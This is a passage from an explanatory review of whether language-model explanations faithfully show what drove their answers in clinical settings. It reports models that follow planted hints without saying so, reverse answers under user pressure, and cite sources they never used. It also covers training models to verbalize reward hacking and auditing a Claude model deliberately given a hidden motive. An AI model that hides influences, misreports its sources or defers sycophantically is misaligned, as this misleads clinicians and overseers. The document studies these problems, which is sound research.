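These drops are far larger than those Lopez and colleagues found when they gave models a clinician's mistaken reasoning. The wording of the hint may explain much of the difference, since a model could treat "the correct answer is B" as an instruction. The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, and a search for set phrases may have missed subtler acknowledgements of the hint. Still, Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, and it never mentioned the hint when the hint was right.

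Finally, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences in medical accuracy, giving ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.0 out of 5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 3.5. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, with averages between 3.8 and 4.0. For ChatGPT-5, their trust in a reply barely correlated with the physicians' rating of its accuracy (0.03) but correlated moderately with its logical consistency (0.50). For Gemini, trust was related to both. The sample is small, and the ratings concern plausibility and quality, not faithfulness.

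### Asking "Are you sure?"

In 2026, *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tested how language models respond when their explanations are challenged, using intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. The models received a prediction of whether a patient would die in hospital, explained it and indicated whether they agreed. When the researchers expressed doubt, instruction-tuned models often reversed their position, and reasoning models did so less often. The explanations also depended heavily on the prediction, and less on the patient's actual outcome.

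When a model reverses its answer after a user challenges it, its first explanation may still have been faithful, because the challenge is new input. As *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes it, a question like "Are you sure?" makes the model process its earlier answer again, and a model that abandons a correct answer may be deferring to the user. But if the model changes its answer while the patient's records stay the same, the findings in those records did not determine the first answer in the way the explanation implied.

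More capable models can still change their answers under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models under increasing pressure in clinical conversations and found that a strong initial diagnosis did not guarantee a stable one. A doctor therefore learns little when a model changes its answer under questioning, and would do better to ask which finding should change the answer and then check that finding.

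### Citations attached afterwards

A citation usually implies that the answer came from the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. When a model answers from memory and then adds a citation, that post-rationalized citation can pass every test of support, but it is unfaithful because the document didn't help cause the answer.

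Wallat's team tested this on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval. The model answered real search questions from five passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer into a passage that did not support the answer, and asked again. A model that cites by meaning should not be affected by the added words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant to the question but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and in 12% when it came from a random document.

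Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the missing comparison with unaltered passages. This comparison undermines results like the 55%, because a model may cite a passage again only because it already cited it for another sentence. Planting words in relevant but uncited passages moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still there.

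Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly less faithful. Chua and Evans found that models trained this way more often acknowledge cues that influence their answers, but Khan and Bhuyan found no similar benefit for citations. Their experiment could have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points, and it did not let the agents run their own searches.

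In the planting test, a model that has to answer from the passages may just be following instructions when it cites one containing the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

### Taking passages away or changing them

Removing text is a more direct way to find out where an answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to write it. Their method finds the causes by deleting random sets of sentences from the model's input and recording the probability *p* that it would still write the same statement. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

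log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v* is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w* measures how much the sentence contributes. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes the other weights to zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the weights for a text of 98 sentences.

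Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the apixaban case the system recommends the low dose with probability 0.90 when it has all the information, 0.88 without the label's rule and 0.10 without the family doctor's remark. On the formula's scale, the rule contributes about 0.2 and the remark about 4.4. The system cites the rule, but its recommendation depends far more on the remark. To calculate these contributions, someone has to rerun the model dozens of times and have access to its probabilities.

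Deleting a passage works less well as a test when the model could have answered from memory, because the probability of its answer barely changes whether or not it used the passage. Instead of deleting passages, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore replaced a fact in them, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared. A model that then gives the false date must be using the passages, and one that gives the original date is answering from memory.

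Across six small and medium-sized open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. It also depended on how far the false date was from the real one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. The four larger models still cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory.

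In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the date from its memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. A clinician would probably find this more useful, because it shows that the two dates disagree.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect which answers came from memory without editing any passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, guessing would pick out the one from memory half the time. Removing one passage at a time did so 54% to 67% of the time. The best method, which compares the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages, did so about 79% of the time. That is still too unreliable to flag individual citations, partly because the method measures whether the model could produce the answer without the passages rather than whether it used them.

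A standard program for checking whether a cited passage supports an answer did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inevitable, since a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers and a good checker should have detected that. The result shows a weakness in the checking programs. Abbas and colleagues are still right that even a perfect checker could not detect a citation added after the answer when the source agrees with it.

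van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the decision to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to find out which ones controlled the citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. When the researchers amplified the relevant parts of the network by 20%, over 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the correctness of the answers. Citing and answering can thus be partly separate processes, at least in this one small model on simple questions.

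### When the cause matters to a clinician

For the 82-year-old in the apixaban case, how the system reached its answer hardly matters, because the label's rule and the patient's figures establish the dose. Similarly, a pharmacist can guess a dose and then confirm it on the label. But this check is enough only if no other part of the label changes the dose.

The dose also depends on whether the patient takes ketoconazole or anything else that interacts with apixaban, and a short quotation can't show that the patient takes none of these. A system might report that it found no interacting drugs without having used the medication list. The doctor can read the whole list or trust the report, but trusting it makes sense only if the report is faithful. So even when the dose follows from a simple rule, the doctor may have to rely partly on the system's account of what it did.

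The actual cause of a system's advice matters more when the decision requires judgement. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation falls often and once had a bleeding ulcer, and the guidelines say to consider both but don't settle whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. A system advises against it and cites the falls and the ulcer, but its advice would have been different if the patient's message had been better written. *The Medium is the Message* (2025) studies this kind of influence, using nine types of changes to patient messages that represent six vulnerable groups. The influence does little harm if the doctor uses the output only as a list of things to consider and the list is complete, but a doctor who also gives the recommendation some weight as a second opinion is letting the patient's writing style affect the decision.

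Hidden causes can also affect later patients. Suppose a hospital's system answers dosing questions from memory while citing the local dosing card, and the hospital then changes a dose on the card. Every citation is correct until the change, but afterwards the system may keep giving the old dose while citing the new card, much as the models did when Abbas and colleagues changed the passages. A doctor will catch this only if they still compare every dose with the card after fifty correct citations.

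If a system has been right for thousands of patients, its track record could replace explanations as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones, because its error rate already includes the effect of any hidden influences. But *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can exploit features peculiar to its training data and then do worse on data from another hospital, so people need to know which features it relies on. For example, a remark about bruising might be a fairly good guide to bleeding risk in one practice's letters but a stock phrase in another's.

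A faithful explanation may also fail to guide a clinician's decision about the next patient. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a nurse is deciding whether to fast-track a patient with a possible heart problem. A chatbot tells her she could avoid fast-tracking if the patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, came back normal and the heart tracing looked less worrying. When she asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the fast track. Both replies might accurately describe what influenced the model, but neither gives her a rule for the next patient with a normal troponin.

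## Training models to report what actually moved them

Tests can show that an explanation left out the real cause of an answer, but they don't improve the explanation. Developers can build a system whose explanation is part of how it works, or train a model to report what influenced it.

### Explanations built into the mechanism

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections and could explain its reasoning. It used several hundred if-then rules. One rule identified a round, Gram-positive organism growing in chains as a streptococcus, with a strength of 0.7 out of 1. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that led to it.

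These traces were faithful because they showed the rules the program had run, but they did not show whether a rule was sound or why it existed. One rule was against prescribing tetracycline to young children, but it did not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor with an unusual case could not judge from the trace whether the rule should still apply.

A neural network has no such rules to print. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) therefore splits the network in two. One part reads the whole text and selects a few passages, and the other makes the prediction from those passages alone. The researchers trained both parts together and penalized selections that had too many words or were scattered.

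This design guarantees that the prediction used only the selected words, but it does not explain why the first part selected them. In the apixaban case, the first part could read the family doctor's remark and then select only the patient's low weight and the label's passage on the reduced dose. The second part would recommend 2.5 mg without receiving the remark, even though the remark determined which words were selected. Two parts trained together can also develop a code in which the choice of words signals the answer, regardless of what the words mean. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the parts separately, which makes a code less likely but still leaves the selection unexplained.

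Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to language models in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model translates a question into a formal program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For apixaban, the model would write down the three criteria and the patient's figures, and the software would count one match and return 5 mg. The remark could not affect the count, but it could affect which rule and figures the model wrote down. A doctor can check those against the label and the chart.

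A short program works for a dosing rule, but few clinical questions can be reduced to one. Most systems will therefore keep explaining their answers in free text, and the remaining option is to train them to give explanations that are more faithful to how they reached the answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the next answer

Counterfactual Simulation Training, the method of Hase and Potts, turns the prediction test for faithfulness into a training signal. It has five steps:

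1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In the cue version, software adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question is the same one without the cue. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely.
2. The model in training answers both questions, with a chain of thought.
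3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, to find out whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
4. The model rewrites its unfaithful reasoning. For cue questions, the new version states outright that the cue influenced the answer. The model gets ten attempts to write something from which the simulator predicts correctly.
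5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the quantity that training minimises for each question is:

−*R* log *p*(faithful response) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(unfaithful response))

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a whole response, reasoning and answer together. The weight *R* is higher when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction.

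For cues, Hase and Potts score the simulator on recall, the share of cue-influenced answers that it detects from the reasoning, and specificity, the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. The combined score is √(recall × specificity), so a model that always cites a cue scores zero, as does one that never cites one. The headline gain of 35 points is measured on this scale. On one dataset of sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the simulator wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of uninfluenced answers.

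| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, cues that favour an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, six cues it never saw in training | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues that argue against an answer | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general exam questions | 51 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical exam questions (trained on the general ones) | 25 | 72 |

Asking the models for better explanations helped much less than training them. The most effective prompt, which described the whole test to Qwen3-235B, added 11 points, compared with 36 from training. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to reason for longer made almost no difference. The training usually lowered the models' accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

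One example is a law question about a man who starts a fire in a restaurant to avoid paying the bill, with a note that the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky favours answer B. Before training, Qwen3-235B mentioned Sapolsky but presented B as the best legal answer. After training, it argued for A, then wrote that it would "defer to his judgment" and answered B. A doctor would gain a lot from an apixaban system that wrote this way, because it would give both the label dose and its reason for departing from it. The recommended dose would still be wrong, since the method rewards the model for admitting an influence but not for resisting it. The doctor would also need to see the chain of thought, which many products hide.

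It is hard to tell from such an example whether the model learned to describe what it was already doing or learned a new routine of working out its own answer and then deferring. The difference matters little to most readers, because the new reasoning is faithful if the model now works that way.

The gain was much smaller on the general questions, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. The reasoning became more useful to the simulator on sentence pairs and one set of ethics questions. On a second ethics set and on law questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on general exam questions.

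A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model guessed which cue to discuss, and wrong guesses did not help the simulator. When the cue is planted in the original question, the model can find the odd sentence and report on it, but when the question might change in any way, it has no hint of what to explain. A doctor who wonders what the system would advise if the patient also took ketoconazole is asking about this second, harder case.

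The failure on cues that argue against an answer is more surprising. These cues, such as a comment that an option is incorrect, changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as the favourable ones did (18% of the time, compared with 22%). When the researchers trained the model on these cues, it learned its training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions barely changed. They suspect the cause is the long-standing trouble language models have with negation.

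This gap could matter in medicine, where much advice is phrased as a warning. "She would do better on the low dose" and "I wouldn't want her on the full dose" push a system towards the same prescription, but only the first resembles the cues on which the training worked.

### Rewarding a mention only when it counts

Cheah and colleagues skip the simulator. They insert details into questions, as in Phi-CCT, and reward the model directly:

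reward = 1 if influence and mention agree; otherwise 0

Training rewards the model when its explanation mentions an inserted detail that changed its answer, or leaves out one that didn't. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the inserted details changed the answer. A model that mentioned every detail, or none, would therefore be right only half the time.

The details were either random adjectives and adverbs or a statement that someone, such as a teacher or colleague, thought a wrong answer was correct. Two models with 8 billion parameters were trained on questions about sentence pairs and social situations. The next table gives the correlation between a detail's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it, before and after training.

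| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Opinions, same datasets | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new datasets | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random words | Random words, same datasets | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Random words | Random words, new datasets | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinions | Random words, same datasets | 0.05 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
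| Random words | Opinions, same datasets | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.06 → 0.07 |

The best result on familiar datasets is 0.664. If the model mentioned half of the details, that would mean that whether a detail influenced the answer matched whether the model mentioned it in about 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. What Qwen3 learned about opinions carried over fully to new datasets, but what either model learned about random words did not.

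The paper's text and results table disagree about its most interesting transfer result. According to the text, a Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions scored 0.178. Because an arbitrary adverb has little in common with a teacher's view, Cheah and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule about disclosing whatever changed its answer. But in the table, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words, and the direction described in the text scored only 0.057. If the table is right, a little transfer still needs explaining, but training on random words taught the models almost nothing about disclosing opinions.

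The team also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given detail had changed its answer. Qwen3 became fairly good at this, with a correlation of 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. But when the supervised models had to explain an answer in ordinary prose, they still failed to state the influences they could detect, and often wrote generic statements, such as that the word had not affected the decision. Asking a system directly, "Did the family doctor's remark change your answer?", may therefore be a better test than reading its explanation, at least after this kind of training.

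A doctor would notice weaknesses in the reward, which checks only whether the inserted word appears, in some form, in the explanation. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Llama chose "give directions in an organized fashion" until the researchers changed the option to "an tutorially organized fashion". It then switched to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation included the word "tutorially" and earned the full reward. But the explanation left out that the word had changed the model's answer, and it included the claim that Remy wouldn't worry about accuracy, which contradicts that answer.

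The influence labels also date from before training. A detail that changed the original model's answer may not change the trained model's, so some of the improvement could come from answers shifting to match the old labels. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure the shift. They found that the trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less to check.

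### Two related approaches

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, verbalization fine-tuning. They collected cases in which a cue had changed a small Llama model's answer but the model had not acknowledged it. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to admit the influence, and trained the Llama model on the edited text. On cues not seen in this training, the share of influences it acknowledged rose from 8% to 43%.

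They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following cues to wrong answers, to simulate a developer's flawed reward. This reward did not favour honesty, yet acknowledgements rose to 94%, compared with 11% for a model that had not received the fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the model was already acknowledging some cues, so the reward reinforced the acknowledgement along with the answer.

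The 94% needs careful interpretation because by then the model followed the cue nearly every time, so it could acknowledge the cue every time and almost never be wrong. Late in training it drifted towards doing this, and it became much worse at distinguishing the cues that had influenced it from those that hadn't. Turpin and colleagues also note that the unseen cues were fairly similar to the training ones. When Hase and Potts ran both methods on GPT-OSS-120B, their method added 27 points to the simulator's score, while verbalization fine-tuning added 5.

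*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original. In one task, an exam question ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for an untrained copy. A different model of the same size, from the Llama family, scored 58.1% after the same training.

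A model could learn to spot influences by studying which kinds of question have easily swayed answers, much as an experienced outsider would, and Llama's score suggests that much can be learned this way. Qwen's copy scored 25 points higher, which suggests that it also drew on something it shared with the original. Mayne and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for models' own explanations, but their models had not been trained to explain themselves.

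The copies can also answer questions about a model's internal workings. When the researchers swapped some of Qwen's internal values for those from a different sentence, its trained copy correctly described the effect on the output 64% of the time. Llama's copy did so 54% of the time. The hint questions are closer to what a clinician needs, though someone still has to ask about a particular sentence. Li and colleagues warn that such reports "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". For a prescription, that could mean running the system again without the remark.

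### Translating internal activity into text

Even after good training, a model's explanation is still something it writes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have been trying to read the causes of a model's answers from the network itself. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the researchers' method, which uses two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry the information in the activation.

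Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Investigators, whether automated or human, normally have to infer such a motive from odd behaviour. Without access to the data used to implant the motive, the auditor in the test identified it 12% to 15% of the time with the translations, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

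A description can allow a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. Descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements. Each activation also takes hundreds of words to describe, so covering a long document is impractical.

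Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without a written chain of thought much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

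Other tools produce less than a full sentence but take less computation to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps a model had used better than earlier versions did, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Such a lens might show that "frailty" was active while a system chose a dose, but it would not by itself show that the idea came from the referral letter.

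### Influences nobody planted

In the training experiments, the researchers knew what might have influenced the model's answer because they had planted a cue or decided what to change. They could remove it, run the model again and reward an honest report. Nobody does this for a stray remark in a real referral letter, so a hospital would be relying on the training with planted cues to carry over to real letters.

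There is some evidence that a trained system would disclose the family doctor's remark more often than an untrained one. The gains for Qwen3-235B were about as large on six unseen cues as on the ones it had trained with, and GPT-OSS-20B, trained on general exam questions, also disclosed its cues on medical ones. The remark is also the sort of influence these methods handle best, because it is a short statement by a named person in favour of one option.

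Other influences look much less like the cues. A patient's writing style isn't a sentence that a model can point to, and nobody planted the detail about the patient's alertness that swayed Claude in the experiment by Matton and colleagues. Hase and Potts found that training on cues did not improve explanations on general questions, and training on general questions did not improve explanations on cues. Developers could turn the Matton experiment into a training method by removing one clinical finding at a time and rewarding explanations that mention the findings whose removal changed the answer. This would need many runs per case and a good list of findings, and it would still miss any influence not on the list.

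When an influence is rare, even a model that reports it well can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose that remarks in referral letters change a system's answer in 20 of 1,000 cases, and that its explanations are as good as the best result on sentence pairs, with 87% of influences detectable and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The explanations would reveal about 17 of the 20 real influences, but they would also suggest about 29 that never happened. Doctors who investigated these reports would find that most were false and might stop checking.

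Researchers also trained the models mainly with cues that pointed to wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues and Cheah and colleagues used only such cues, and Hase and Potts used them 80% of the time in their main experiments. In a hospital, much of the outside opinion in a patient's record is sound, and a doctor also needs to know when a system is repeating a sound opinion.

The medical exam result is the only one from these training studies that comes close to clinical work. The test used two-option questions, a planted cue and another AI model as the reader. The score rose from 25 to 72, which is a good reason to try the method on real letters and charts, with clinicians as the readers.

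## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even if a hospital trains its AI system to report honestly what influenced an answer, it may still not know whether doctors who read those reports catch more mistakes. To test this, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation, and record how often they follow it. If an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, it has made them more trusting but no better at telling the two apart.

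### Why most explanations may not help

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the AI's advice easier to verify than the problem is to solve. They are concerned with single decisions, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person has the final say. Their standard is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The argument has five steps:

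1. To beat the AI alone, the person has to reject some of its wrong advice. To beat the person alone, the pair needs the person to accept some right advice. The person therefore has to tell right advice from wrong in the case at hand.
2. A person who can't do this can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it, and neither policy beats the better of the two.
3. Solving the problem from scratch would show whether the advice is right, but then the advice has saved no work.
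4. An explanation therefore helps to the extent that it makes checking an answer cheaper than finding one.
5. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, which rarely lets the reader check whether the answer is right.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that highlights a path through a maze to show that one exists. Finding a path can mean trying every turn, but tracing a highlighted one is quick. They compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, which can take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. In the apixaban case, showing the label's rule next to the patient's three figures makes the answer similarly quick to check. Highlighting the words in a film review that made an AI choose "positive" doesn't let a reader confirm that answer, because the reviewer may well have praised the special effects and still hated the film.

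The benefit of good checking is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right and *h* the share that the person gets right alone. If the person always recognises right advice and works out the other cases unaided, then:

joint accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, because its wrong answers do no damage. Real readers follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice. If they follow a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, the formula becomes:

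joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + [*a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)] × *h*

The table applies it to a hypothetical AI that is right 80% of the time and a doctor who is right 70% of the time when working alone.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 87% |
| 100% | 0% | 94% |

A doctor who follows 70% of the AI's advice regardless of whether it is right does worse than one who follows all of it. The figures are also optimistic because they assume the doctor gets 70% of the cases the AI missed right. If those cases are hard for everyone and the doctor gets only 20% of them right, even perfect checking gives 84% accuracy.

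To support the last step of their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 published results. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and only three showed complementary performance. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

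Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, such as the 82-year-old's prescription. They accept that faithful explanations may help a reader learn over time what an AI is good at.

### Objections to the argument

The list of 29 results is weaker evidence than it looks because the results were already published when Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. Among written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, they classed the ones that failed as unverifiable and the interactive ones that worked as verifiable. These classifications may be correct, but a fair test would require classifying the explanations before running the experiment.

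The second step is also too strong, as Fok and Weld partly concede. An explanation that doesn't verify a particular answer could still help a doctor learn when to be suspicious of the system. A doctor may learn that a system is unreliable for patients on dialysis, just as an experienced photographer knows that a camera's automatic exposure goes wrong in snow and overrides it there without any explanation from the camera.

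AI answers are harder to check when the question is which option is best, as it often is in medicine. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. Highlighting the path to that exit hardly helps, because the reader would still have to measure the paths to the others. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Diagnosis usually requires the same kind of comparison, so a convincing argument for one disease doesn't rule out that another fits better.

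Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people choose whether to check. They weigh the effort of working through the task against the effort and risk of relying on the AI. In five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped with mazes, overreliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. So people who ignore explanations are not necessarily incapable of using them. A rough version of the trade-off is that a person will check when:

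(chance that the advice is wrong) × (value of catching the error) > effort of checking

This fits Fok and Weld's account and extends it. A doctor who has seen fifty correct citations may skip even an easy check if they think the chance of an error is near zero. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, similarly notes that people defer to an AI's output more often the harder it is to corroborate.

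Early clinical tests mostly used visual explanations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Highlighting identifies the areas a model used, but clinicians still have to interpret them.

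Studies of specialists have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the influential pixels raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. But Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a benefit from explanations written in terms that dermatologists use. The 76 dermatologists in their study had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations.

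The difference supports a loose version of Fok and Weld's theory. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a particular pattern can look for the pattern, which is a partial check. But the gain was small and uneven. Chanda and colleagues report that 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average could also have risen because the explanations led dermatologists to accept more correct predictions, without helping them reject wrong ones.

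*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested the idea more directly, using chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. It supports the view that verifiable explanations prompt people to look at the image again. But each X-ray always came with the same advice, right or wrong, so the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the effect of a difficult X-ray.

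### Skin images, laypeople and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared written explanations with other kinds on a larger scale. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Everyone in it looked at 12 photographs of skin, half of them of light skin and half of dark, and got an AI's prediction in one of four forms:

- the prediction and the model's confidence
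- the same with a heat map of the image regions that contributed to it
- the same with similar images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

In half the conditions, people gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, and in the other half they saw the prediction first. Everyone made two decisions about each photograph, one with the AI's help and one without.

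The 623 laypeople each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. With its help, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mainly because they recognised more harmless moles. The table gives the change in percentage points for each form.

| What came with the prediction | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
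| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every form of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. They still gave the best results overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would work better than showing the prediction alone for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. An explanation can therefore look helpful when judged by average accuracy, even if it makes errors harder to catch.

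Laypeople trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that the mole's two halves did not match. This is a real warning sign of melanoma and a plausible description of an irregular mole. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that a written explanation often made laypeople more confident in a wrong answer.

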